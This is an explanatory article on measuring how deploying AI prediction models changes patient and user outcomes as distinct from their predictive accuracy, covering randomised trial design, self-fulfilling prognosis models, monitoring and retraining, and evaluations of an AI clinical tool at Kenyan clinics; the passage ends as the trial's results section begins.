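# Measuring how deploying an AI model changes outcomes, as distinct from how accurately it predicts

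## Prediction accuracy and the effect of deployment

The deployment effect of an AI model is the difference between how people fare, on average, when an organisation uses the model and how they would fare if it did not. Hospitals use models to estimate which patients are about to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, schools use them to identify pupils likely to drop out, and some courts give judges a score for the chance that a defendant will reoffend. Developers usually test such models for accuracy by comparing their predictions with what later happened. Accuracy doesn't show whether anyone ends up better off, because a prediction changes nothing until somebody acts on it. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that a model in use is more like a new policy than a prediction problem, and that evaluators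 should measure how introducing it changes outcomes.

People often confuse a model's accuracy on its own, the accuracy of people who use it, and the effect on people of an organisation deploying it. A model's accuracy can differ widely from that of its users, as one experiment with physicians shows. The physicians diagnosed written cases, some with access to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and some without. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI-assisted diagnosis, the model alone scored 92%. Physicians with access to it scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the cases were written ones, the experiment did not measure any effect on patients' health.

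Accuracy has two main parts, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a model ranks people who have an event above people who do not. It is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who has the event than to a randomly chosen person who does not; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Sánchez notes that one sepsis model already in hospital use reached an AUC of only 0.63 when outside researchers tested it. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 20% have the event. Halving all of that model's predictions would ruin its calibration without changing its AUC. Good overall scores also don't show that a model's prediction for an individual is reliable. *Identify the underlying true model from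 other models for clinical practice* cites studies in which models with similar performance gave the same patient contradictory risks.

A hospital can check a model's accuracy on its own current patients with a silent trial, in which the model runs in the background and staff never see its output. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) mentions a silent trial of a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. The model did worse than before, partly because the infants' ages and the mix of left and right kidneys had shifted. A silent trial can reveal such problems before anyone relies on the model, but it cannot measure the effect of deployment, because output that staff never see cannot change patients' care.

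### The deployment effect

Statisticians write the effect as a subtraction:

E[Y(deployed)] − E[Y(not deployed)]

Y is the outcome, for instance 1 if a patient dies within 30 days and 0 if the patient survives. Y(deployed) is the outcome a patient would have if the hospital deployed the model, and Y(not deployed) is the outcome the same patient would have if it did not. Every patient has both of these potential outcomes, but only one occurs. E is the average over everyone in the population, including people for whom the model never raises an alert. When Y marks a death, a result of −0.002 means that deployment leads to two fewer deaths per thousand patients.

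The formula depends on a fuller specification, called the estimand, which states the people, the two courses of action, the outcome and the time period being studied. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, treat the relevant question as whether care guided by AI beats usual care. "Usual care" most needs defining, because a model's effect depends on what it is compared with. Not deploying a sepsis model, for example, might mean having no alert, keeping an older rule-based alert, or spending the money on another nurse.

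The effect of deploying a model is the difference between outcomes with it and outcomes without it, but accuracy studies collect data only on outcomes without it. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) explains this in terms of the treatment policy, the rule or habit by which doctors treat people with given characteristics. A validation study measures how well a model predicts under the existing policy, yet the model is deployed to change how doctors treat some patients. Validating the model on new patients does not solve this problem, and the paper describes a lung cancer model that could stay accurate while its use harmed patients.

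### From prediction to outcome

A prediction affects a patient's outcome through several steps, and some of the possible benefit is lost at each one. The model estimates the patient's risk. Software displays the estimate to someone, often as an alert once the risk passes a threshold. That person decides whether to respond. A response leads to an action, such as giving antibiotics, which may or may not change the outcome.

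A hypothetical example shows how few of a model's correct predictions can change outcomes. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 patients will have a serious event unless someone treats them, and the model flags 400 of the 500. Clinicians would have spotted and treated 60% of those 400 without the model, so an alert can make a difference for only the other 160. Clinicians act on half of these alerts, so 80 more patients get treatment. Treatment prevents a quarter of events, so the model averts 20, and the deployment effect is −20/10,000, or −0.002.

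The model makes 400 correct flags but prevents only 20 events. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) shows that the number of correct flags is only an upper limit on the events a model can prevent. If treatment multiplies everyone's risk by the same factor ρ, and every alert brings a treatment the patient would otherwise have missed, the model prevents (1 − ρ) times the number of correct flags. With ρ = 0.75, that is 100 events. The fall from 100 to 20 comes entirely from alerts that clinicians ignored and patients they would have treated anyway, and an accuracy study counts neither.

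Changing one number at a time shows where improvement pays:

| Change | Correctly flagged | Not treated without the model | Extra patients treated | Events averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 400 | 160 | 80 | 20 |
| Model flags 450 | 450 | 180 | 90 | 22.5 |
| Model flags all 500 | 500 | 200 | 100 | 25 |
| Clinicians act on 75% of alerts | 400 | 160 | 120 | 30 |

Getting clinicians to respond more often to the existing model would avert more events than replacing it with a model that missed nobody. The number of events averted depends just as much on how patients would be treated without the model. In a hospital whose clinicians already treat 80% of the patients the model flags, the original model averts 10 events instead of 20, even though its accuracy is the same.

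The table also assumes that the 50 extra patients whom a better model finds are like the rest. If they are obvious cases whom clinicians would treat anyway, finding them averts no events. If clinicians would have overlooked all of them, finding them averts 6.25 more events, not 2.5. *Just Trial Once* (2025) simulates two new alerting models. The one that predicted disease more accurately improved survival less, because clinicians were already watching many of the patients it flagged. Schuler and colleagues describe two models that each catch 100 events and miss 100, so they have the same sensitivity (the share of events flagged). But one catches patients who are too ill to respond to treatment, and the other catches patients who would respond.

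Deployed alerts have failed to change care much for different reasons. *Tempo* (2025) describes a hospital sepsis tool whose first version detected signs of sepsis already present. Staff found it largely redundant because it mostly flagged patients they were already monitoring or treating. The developers then built a version that predicted sepsis before onset, but it changed patient management even less. They suspected this was because patients looked stable when the alert fired and staff had no established action to take.

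The 20 averted events don't account for harm from false alarms. Suppose the model also flags 1,600 of the 9,500 patients who were never going to have the event, and clinicians, who would have treated none of them without the model, act on half of these alerts too. Another 800 people then get a treatment that cannot help them. If it causes 8 of them (1%) harm as serious as the event, the net gain falls from 20 to 12. At 2.5%, there is no net gain. Acting on more alerts increases both the benefits and the harms, so it is worth pursuing only if the benefits already exceed the harms.

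Net benefit measures this trade-off. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends calculating it at a risk threshold chosen in advance, at or above which someone will act. Net benefit improves on the AUC, but the usual calculation uses only correct flags and false alarms, so it does not account for patients whom clinicians would have treated anyway or for alerts they ignore.

### Effects that bypass the individual prediction

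Some effects of deployment, most plainly the added workload for staff, occur outside the chain for the flagged patient. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large academic health system where pop-up alerts fired 53,106 times a month for inpatients and took up about 71 hours of staff time. That is roughly five seconds per alert, which suggests staff gave them little thought. Elsewhere, staff ignored as many as 96% of alerts. A new model's alerts add to this workload and may make staff less responsive to existing alerts.

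Staff have limited attention even when they take every alert seriously. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) reports that sepsis alerts at the New York hospital system NYP go to a physician assistant who typically covers 200 patients in a shift and can check on only a limited number of them. In the paper's model of the service, new alerts and patients already under treatment compete for that time, first come, first served, so a false alarm early in the shift can prevent a check on a real case later. In the worked example, the AI model leaves 8,000 of the 10,000 patients unflagged. If the alerts drew enough attention away from those 8,000 to raise their risk by a quarter of a percentage point, there would be 20 additional events, offsetting the 20 averted.

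Spillovers can also be beneficial. In August 2024 the Chinese retailer Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer service workers either to handle all their chats themselves or to supervise an AI agent that took the standardised ones. The agent resolved chats rather than making predictions, but spillovers need to be counted in both cases. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* that customers' ratings, on a five-point scale, fell by 0.412 points in the chats eligible for the AI. Ratings rose by 0.091 points in the other 94% of chats, which workers still handled themselves, apparently because they switched away from those chats less often. The change in ratings across all chats was not statistically significant, although an evaluation of only the eligible chats would have shown a clear decline.

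Deploying an AI model may also change how well people work without it. Sánchez reviews a Polish study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After AI assistance became routine, the share of unassisted examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was a before-and-after comparison, so something else that changed over the same months may explain the drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after AI assistance. Among the less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Once the researchers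 adjusted for differences between patients, the final rate was not clearly different from the first. Experienced doctors' rates barely changed. The Norwegian trial has a similar weakness to the Polish study, because its doctors all went through the phases in the same order, so the two studies don't settle whether AI assistance erodes doctors' skill.

Wang and Baiocchi formalize these changes over time in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026). Their global effect compares assistance on every decision with assistance on none. At any moment, the global effect is the sum of an immediate effect, which is what assistance does for a first-time user, and a habituation effect, which is what past exposure adds or takes away. A tool might help at first and then lose its value as users tire of it or begin to agree with it uncritically. They separately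 define a skilling effect, which is the effect that remains when someone loses the tool after long use.

The deployment effect includes all of this because an organisation cannot adopt the alerts without the rest. It is therefore also called the "total effect". Separate estimates for flagged patients or first-time users help explain the total effect and may suggest improvements, but no single estimate can replace it.

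### What randomisation contributes

Nobody can observe a patient both with and without the model. Comparing hospitals that bought it with hospitals that did not is risky, since the buyers may be richer, better staffed or more worried about sepsis. Random assignment removes that difficulty. If a coin toss decides who comes under the model, then

E[Y | assigned to the model] = E[Y(deployed) | assigned to the model] = E[Y(deployed)]

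People assigned to the model experience its deployment, and the coin toss that assigns them is unrelated to how people would fare with or without the model. Their average outcome therefore estimates what the average would be if the model were deployed for everyone. Likewise, the control group's average estimates what it would be without deployment, and the difference between the two averages estimates the deployment effect.

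The measured difference between groups is only an estimate, since chance can still put sicker patients in one group. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value 95% of the time over many repetitions of the study. For the less experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI's removal were 1.03 times the odds before it, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.34. Given a starting detection rate of 31.9%, that interval corresponds to a rate of roughly 27% to 39% after removal, so the result is compatible with either a modest loss or a modest gain in skill.

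Trials of models should normally use intention-to-treat analysis, which compares groups as the researchers assigned them, whether or not anyone used the model. If the analysis excluded patients whose alerts were ignored, the remaining patients would no longer be comparable with the controls, because clinicians choose which alerts to act on. Ignored alerts are also part of deployment, so an estimate of its effect should include them.

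Deciding whom or what to randomise is harder. If individual patients are randomised, the same clinician sees alerts for some patients and not for others, and may carry habits learned from the alerts over to the controls. This contamination usually makes a model look less effective than it is. Diverting attention from the controls to the patients with alerts makes it look more effective. *Negative Spillover* (2023) discusses an intensive care trial that added a machine-learning alert system to the usual one for some patients and reported that hospital deaths fell by more than half. If staff found the time for those patients by neglecting the controls, some of the difference reflects harm to the control group.

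Raji and Liu point out that the design of a trial can alter how people respond to the model. They suggest that a decision-maker may follow a score more readily after seeing it in most cases, and less readily after too many high-risk flags or visible mistakes. A trial that shows a judge the score in half of their cases may therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect of full deployment. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of the 274 randomised trials in their review took such adaptation into account.

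Cluster randomisation deals with much of this by assigning whole groups, such as clinicians, wards or clinics, to use or not use the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call it the ultimate test of a new treatment policy. Wang and Baiocchi find that the most efficient way to measure the global effect alone is to give each decision-maker assistance either always or never. For researchers who also want to separate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects, they propose a more complex design that needs more decision-makers, some of whom start using assistance late while others stop early.

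All these designs need large samples. If false alarms are ignored and clinicians treat none of the 100 cases that the model misses, 440 of the 10,000 patients in the earlier example have the event without the model, and 420 have it with the model. A trial with 10,000 patients in each group and exactly these results would report a difference of −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.8 to +0.4, so it could not show whether the model was useful or harmful. It would need about 160,000 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Cluster randomisation increases that number further because patients on the same ward tend to resemble each other. With 500 patients per ward and 1% of the variation in outcomes lying between wards, the number rises about sixfold.

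This is why so many trials measure something that is more common or happens sooner than the final outcome, which is what eventually happens to the person, such as death, illness, graduation or rearrest. A process outcome records what professionals do, such as how soon they give antibiotics. A surrogate outcome stands in for the final one. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial counted polyps of at least 5 mm as a stand-in for adenomas. Doctors care about finding adenomas because higher detection rates are associated with fewer later cancers and deaths. A model can improve a process or surrogate outcome without changing the final one if the two are only weakly linked.

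Researchers disagree about which models need a trial before use. When they cannot randomise, they estimate a model's effect by adjusting for measured differences between people for whom it was and was not used, comparing changes over time in places that did and did not adopt it, or comparing people just above and just below the risk threshold that triggers action.

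## Cancer prognosis: an accurate model that harms patients

Using a model to decide who gets treatment can harm patients, and that harm can make the model look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to give it to fewer people. The centre decides to treat only the patients likely to live longest, assuming the side effects are justifiable for them. Researchers therefore build a model that predicts the chance of surviving six months from how fast the tumour was growing before treatment. Fast-growing tumours are more aggressive, so the model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients who have them, and the centre stops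 treating those patients.

But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds treatment from the patients it would help and continues to treat patients who do not benefit. Survival in the fast-growing group gets worse, which widens the gap between the groups, so the model still ranks patients well after deployment.

Doctors use some real scores this way. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to prevent overtreatment of patients with a poor predicted outcome, for whom doctors expect treatment to be futile. However, van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data, so their paper shows that this kind of harm can happen but not how often it does.

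Withholding treatment can also hide the evidence that a prediction was wrong. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from patients they expect not to recover, and nobody finds out whether those patients would have recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) compares ten models that predict recovery, each handling these unknown outcomes differently. Among patients with known outcomes, the models' AUCs did not differ significantly, so accuracy was no basis for choosing among the methods.

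### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and at first treats them all. The model predicts survival correctly for both groups. The centre then stops treating the fast-growing group.

| Group | Predicted survival | Treated before | Treated after | Survival before | Survival after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
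| Slow-growing | 70% | 100 | 100 | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 100 | 0 | 50% | 30% |
| All patients | 60% | 200 | 100 | 60% | 50% |

Because the model makes only two different predictions, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deaths that were among patients with fast-growing ones. Before deployment, these shares are 70 of 120 survivors and 50 of 80 deaths, which gives an AUC of 0.60. After deployment, they are 70 of 100 survivors and 70 of 100 deaths, so the AUC rises to 0.70 even though 20 more patients have died.

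### Why discrimination can improve

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is no quirk of the numbers. In their setup, patients differ in one feature x with two values, here slow or fast growth. The model f(x) predicts the chance of an outcome, here survival. Let s₁(x) be a group's chance of survival with treatment and s₀(x) its chance without. The earlier treatment policy is old(x), which is 1 if doctors treated the group and 0 if they did not. The new policy uses a threshold λ:

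new(x) = 1 if f(x) > λ, and 0 otherwise

The proof assumes that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, that they now treat only one of the groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. In the paper, a deployment is self-fulfilling if AUC(new) ≥ AUC(old), and harmful if some group's outcomes get worse.

Under these assumptions, deployment is always self-fulfilling if treatment never lowers survival in either group (s₁(x) ≥ s₀(x)). Taking treatment away from a group is harmful exactly when treatment raises its survival (s₁(x) > s₀(x)). Both conditions hold in the radiotherapy example, and neither depends on how accurate the model was before deployment.

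This happens because when patients with fast-growing tumours lose an effective treatment, some who would have survived die instead. That leaves fewer fast-growing tumours among the survivors and more among the deaths, so both of the shares that make up the AUC go up.

The AUC would also rise if the centre had previously treated no one and began giving an effective treatment to the group with the better prognosis. That group's survival would improve and the gap would widen, this time to patients' benefit. What a change in AUC means therefore depends on the earlier policy and on how doctors use the prediction:

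| How doctors use the prediction | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients likely to survive | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat patients likely to survive | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat patients at high risk of a heart attack | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat patients at high risk of a heart attack | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

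The harmful case in the last row requires a treatment that makes high-risk patients worse. This is less likely than the radiotherapy case because most treatments must show an average benefit before doctors can use them. They may still harm a subgroup, however.

The paper also includes calculations for many combinations of treatment effects and patient mixes. Some harmful deployments raised the AUC even without extreme treatment effects or large differences in how well treatment worked in the two groups. The increase was sometimes more than 0.1.

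### What calibration can detect

In the worked example, calibration does register the change, because the model predicts 50% survival for the fast-growing group and only 30% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result: if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, its use has not changed the outcome it predicts. Calibration before deployment means that f(x) equals each group's survival under the old policy, and calibration afterwards means that it equals survival under the new one. Survival must then be the same under both. The change in a group's survival is

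[new(x) − old(x)] × [s₁(x) − s₀(x)]

For the fast-growing group, the product is (0 − 1) × (0.50 − 0.30) = −0.20. It is zero only if doctors treat the group as they did before or if treatment does not affect the group's survival. The paper concludes that a model that stays calibrated is not useful for treatment decisions.

That conclusion applies only to the outcome the model predicts. If the centre had instead stopped treating the slow-growing group, survival would have stayed at 70% and 50%, and the model would have remained perfectly calibrated. But 100 patients would have avoided the side effects, which was the centre's aim.

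Poor calibration after deployment doesn't prove harm either. A policy that raised the fast-growing group's survival to 70% would put the predictions off by the same 20 percentage points. The direction of the error is a better clue. Survival below the prediction suggests harm, though an influx of sicker patients could also cause it.

### Useful models that look worse

A model that helps doctors prevent the events it predicts will often look less accurate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model labels 100 patients high-risk and 100 low-risk, and that without treatment 40 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients have heart attacks. The model's AUC is 0.70. Doctors then give the high-risk group a preventive drug, which cuts its heart attacks to 20. Total heart attacks fall from 50 to 30, and the AUC falls to 0.60. If the drug cut the high-risk group's heart attacks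 to 5, the AUC would be 0.41, worse than chance, even though the model had helped prevent 35 heart attacks.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a published model based on health records. They assumed that some of the patients whom the model had flagged but nobody had treated would get treatment, and that it would sometimes work. The AUC fell markedly as treatment became more common and more effective, although the model's predictions stayed the same.

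This is a problem for hospitals that monitor a model by its accuracy. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* recommends tracking measures such as sensitivity and positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who have the event). In the heart attack example, sensitivity falls from 80% to 67% and positive predictive value from 40% to 20%. A hospital that interpreted these drops as the model getting worse might withdraw a model that was preventing heart attacks. *Validation is not enough* sorts changes in accuracy by whether they reflect time, the patient population or workflow. That scheme classes a fall in the number of events as a population change, even if the model caused it.

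Regulators have not resolved the problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues find that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency focuses on predictive performance. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, US and European authorities stress monitoring but do not say how to detect a decline in performance.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) warns that checking a model's accuracy only among untreated patients, whose outcomes no treatment has altered, can produce false alarms. This is because untreated patients disproportionately have low predicted risk and because clinicians' trust in the model changes over time. If clinicians treat everyone the model flags, no untreated high-risk patients remain to check. Hiding the model's output for a random selection of patients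 would give a fair test, but Ansari and colleagues object that this may endanger those patients once staff rely on the model.

Ansari and colleagues instead propose estimating what the model's accuracy would have been if it had not changed anyone's care. For sensitivity, the formula is

1 − (rate of events without an alert) ÷ (observed event rate − deployment effect)

Both rates are shares of all patients. In the heart attack example, the observed event rate is 15% and the deployment effect is −10 percentage points, so the rate without the model would be 25%. Heart attacks in unflagged patients make up 5 of those 25 percentage points. The corrected sensitivity is 1 − 5/25, or 80%, the same as before deployment.

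The correction worked well in their simulations, but it assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts. It also needs a sound estimate of how well the treatment works, which is hard to get if doctors choose whom to treat for reasons that aren't in the data. And the formula includes the deployment effect, so a hospital has to estimate whether the model helps patients before it can correct the model's accuracy.

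Monitoring accuracy can still reveal a fault, particularly alongside checks for missing or delayed input data. Preventing events doesn't distort those checks. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes the view that monitoring should aim to limit patients' exposure to a faulty model as well as estimate changes in its performance. On that view, a drop in accuracy is a good reason to investigate, although either a faulty model or a successful one could cause it.

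### Retraining on altered records

Developers often respond to falling accuracy by retraining the model on recent records, but those records include outcomes that the model has already changed. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, using data from 130,000 patients, including intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. Whenever a correct prediction of death led to a successful intervention, they changed the recorded outcome to survival. They then trained the next model on these records, in which some patients with all the signs of high risk had survived.

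Even when only 5% of correct predictions led to a prevented death, one round of retraining reduced the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. With every model set to catch 90% of deaths, the share of survivors correctly left unflagged fell from 44% to 27%. The simulation also turned 1% of correct low-risk predictions into deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because the model had rated them safe. Prevented deaths may therefore not account for the whole decline in performance.

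Using one model can also degrade the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that used a model to prevent acute kidney injury and later trained a new one to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. When half of the first model's correct predictions led to prevention, 185 of those patients survived instead, and the new model's AUC was 0.83 rather than 0.86.

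The researchers tried giving the new models information about which patients had received an intervention because of a prediction, and also leaving those patients out, but neither fully restored performance. They recommend that hospitals record when staff act on a prediction, because otherwise nobody can tell which patients' outcomes a model may have changed. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the study's published version also recommends that developers simulate their updating strategy at each site before using a model there.

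Scotland has faced this problem with its SPARRA score, which estimates the risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year for almost the entire population. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes the fourth version, which was trained on records from 2013 to 2018, when general practitioners (GPs) could already see scores from the third. If people with a certain risk factor have a 40% chance of admission, and GPs who see their high scores provide extra care that halves it, a new version trained on those records would put the risk at 20%. If it replaced the old version, GPs might stop the extra care and the risk would return to 40%. Liley and colleagues suggest showing GPs the higher of the old and new scores, which slightly worsens discrimination and calibration.

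The same problem complicates comparisons between the versions. Among the 50,000 people each version rated highest, about 4,000 more were admitted from the new version's group than from the old version's. The new version may be better at finding people at risk, but if GPs had prevented admissions among people with high scores on the old version, part of the gap would reflect admissions that the old version helped prevent.

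### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Van Amsterdam and colleagues say they kept their setup simple on purpose. They leave three cases to future work: features with more than two values, rules without a threshold, and earlier policies that treated only some patients.

The assumption about the earlier policy matters because, if the centre was already treating some patients in each group and not others, the AUC can rise whether average survival improves or worsens. Suppose the centre had been treating half of each group, chosen at random, and the model leads it to treat all the slow-growing tumours and none of the fast-growing ones. Survival before deployment is again 70% in the slow-growing group and 50% in the fast-growing group. If radiotherapy adds 20 percentage points to survival in the slow-growing group and 10 in the fast-growing group, survival becomes 80% and 45%. Overall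 survival rises from 60% to 62.5%, and the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.69. If the benefits are reversed, survival becomes 75% and 40%. Overall survival falls to 57.5%, but the AUC still rises, to 0.68.

When a feature takes many values, losing treatment can change how patients rank within the untreated group, so a harmful policy may lower the AUC. The calibration result generalizes better, because a calibrated model's average prediction equals the average outcome. If the model is calibrated before and after deployment and the mix of patients has not changed, the average outcome must also stay the same, however many features the model uses and whatever rule doctors follow. Deployment could still help some patients and harm others with the same predicted risk.

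The model does less harm if clinicians follow it only some of the time, but it may still do some. If doctors in the original example withheld radiotherapy from a random half of the fast-growing group, there would be 10 extra deaths instead of 20, and the AUC would rise to 0.65. Doctors who could tell which patients would benefit from radiotherapy, and overrode the model for them, could avoid all the extra deaths. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* shows that choosing the model with the best AUC is not optimal when staff have limited capacity and follow the model's advice inconsistently.

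### What to report instead

For each level of predicted risk, an evaluation should report what share of patients doctors treated and how all the patients fared, both before and after deployment. In the radiotherapy example, those figures would show that treatment of patients with fast-growing tumors fell from 100% to zero and their survival fell from 50% to 30%. The evaluation should also count side effects, because the policy was meant to reduce them.

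Other changes in care can distort such a before-and-after comparison, so van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial. They advise against relying on changes in AUC to evaluate new models, but suggest using them to look for harm from models already deployed without a proper evaluation.

Hospitals can sometimes estimate the effect of a policy before deployment, using an existing trial that randomly assigned patients to treatment or no treatment. In *From algorithms to action*, van Amsterdam and colleagues describe selecting the patients whose random assignment matches what the policy would have given them and averaging their outcomes. With the survival rates from the worked example, and with radiotherapy making no difference to slow-growing tumours, such a trial would give these estimates:

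| Policy | Patients treated | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 200 | 60% |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 100 | 50% |
| Treat only fast-growing tumours | 100 | 60% |

Treating only the fast-growing tumours would halve the use of radiotherapy without causing any more deaths. The estimates assume that doctors follow each policy fully, so the effect could be smaller in practice.

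The centre could have found that policy by using a model that predicts each patient's outcome under each available treatment, the kind van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend. Such a model would predict a 70% chance of survival for the slow-growing group with or without radiotherapy, and for the fast-growing group 50% with it and 30% without. These models are harder to build because a single trial is usually too small to cover many patient characteristics, and ordinary medical records are suitable only if they include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

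## Kenyan clinics: fewer errors but no measured change in treatment failure

Researchers have evaluated an AI tool twice at Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. The first study counted errors in clinicians' notes and found fewer among clinicians who had the tool. The second, a cluster randomised trial, followed patients for two weeks and found no clear difference in their outcomes.

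AI Consult checks a clinician's notes during the visit. Whenever the clinician finishes an important field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. A green mark means the model found no problem, and a yellow mark offers advice that the clinician can choose to open. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing the visit, but can still ignore its advice. Most users are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and treat patients without a doctor present. Because AI Consult gives advice instead of a risk estimate, it has no AUC, and the closest measure of its accuracy is how often experts agree with its advice.

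### Counting errors in clinicians' notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half it ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. The main comparison starts on 1 March, after a month in which clinicians got used to the tool and Penda sped up its responses.

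The researchers had 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, review the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The physicians scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. In relative terms, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The study's other figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

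Two physicians rated 1,387 of the visits, and they often disagreed. Their agreement on whether there was a treatment error was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Since the raters did not know who had the tool, their disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one.

The results also depended on how Penda promoted the tool. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with it, which could easily be chance. Penda then coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with colleagues in resolving red alerts. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among clinicians who could not see the alerts. The 13% reduction therefore reflects both the tool and the coaching.

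Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no outcome data. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### Why an error rating is not a patient outcome

Physicians rating the notes could judge only what the clinician wrote down. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were typically about 600 characters long, compared with 490 without the tool. A fuller note may get a better rating even if the patient receives the same care. The measured reduction in treatment errors was 13% when physicians rated the notes and 22% when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did. Korom and colleagues suggest that the difference may be because a language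 model had already checked the notes written with AI Consult during the visit.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians who saw only the written records preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The revised plans were also no closer to the examining physicians' own plans. Checked against laboratory tests, the health workers did not detect significantly more cases of malaria, urinary infection or anaemia after the feedback.

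The result may not carry over to Nairobi, because the Nigerian health workers had less training than Penda's clinical officers and said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. But Korom and colleagues' raters, like the academic physicians in Kano, saw only the notes, so their ratings could have the same weakness.

An error in treatment often makes no difference to how the patient feels. Raters found treatment errors in more than half of the visits at Penda, but only about 4% of the patients who answered a follow-up call were not feeling better a week later. One reason is that much of primary care is for illnesses that clear up on their own, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Some errors may even please patients.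 Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medication sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication.

People nevertheless took the error figures as evidence about health. Okumu (2026) recalls in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* that the figures felt like a turning point to people in the field, who had waited years for evidence of AI's effect on health outcomes in poorer countries.

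### The randomised trial

The trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers at the 16 clinics, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 to use the same record system with the tool switched off. They chose not to randomise individual patients because of the risk of contamination.

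By 16 July, the researchers had enrolled 9,691 patients, of whom they analysed 9,347. The trial left out planned visits, such as vaccinations, and patients who needed emergency treatment. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group each patient was in.

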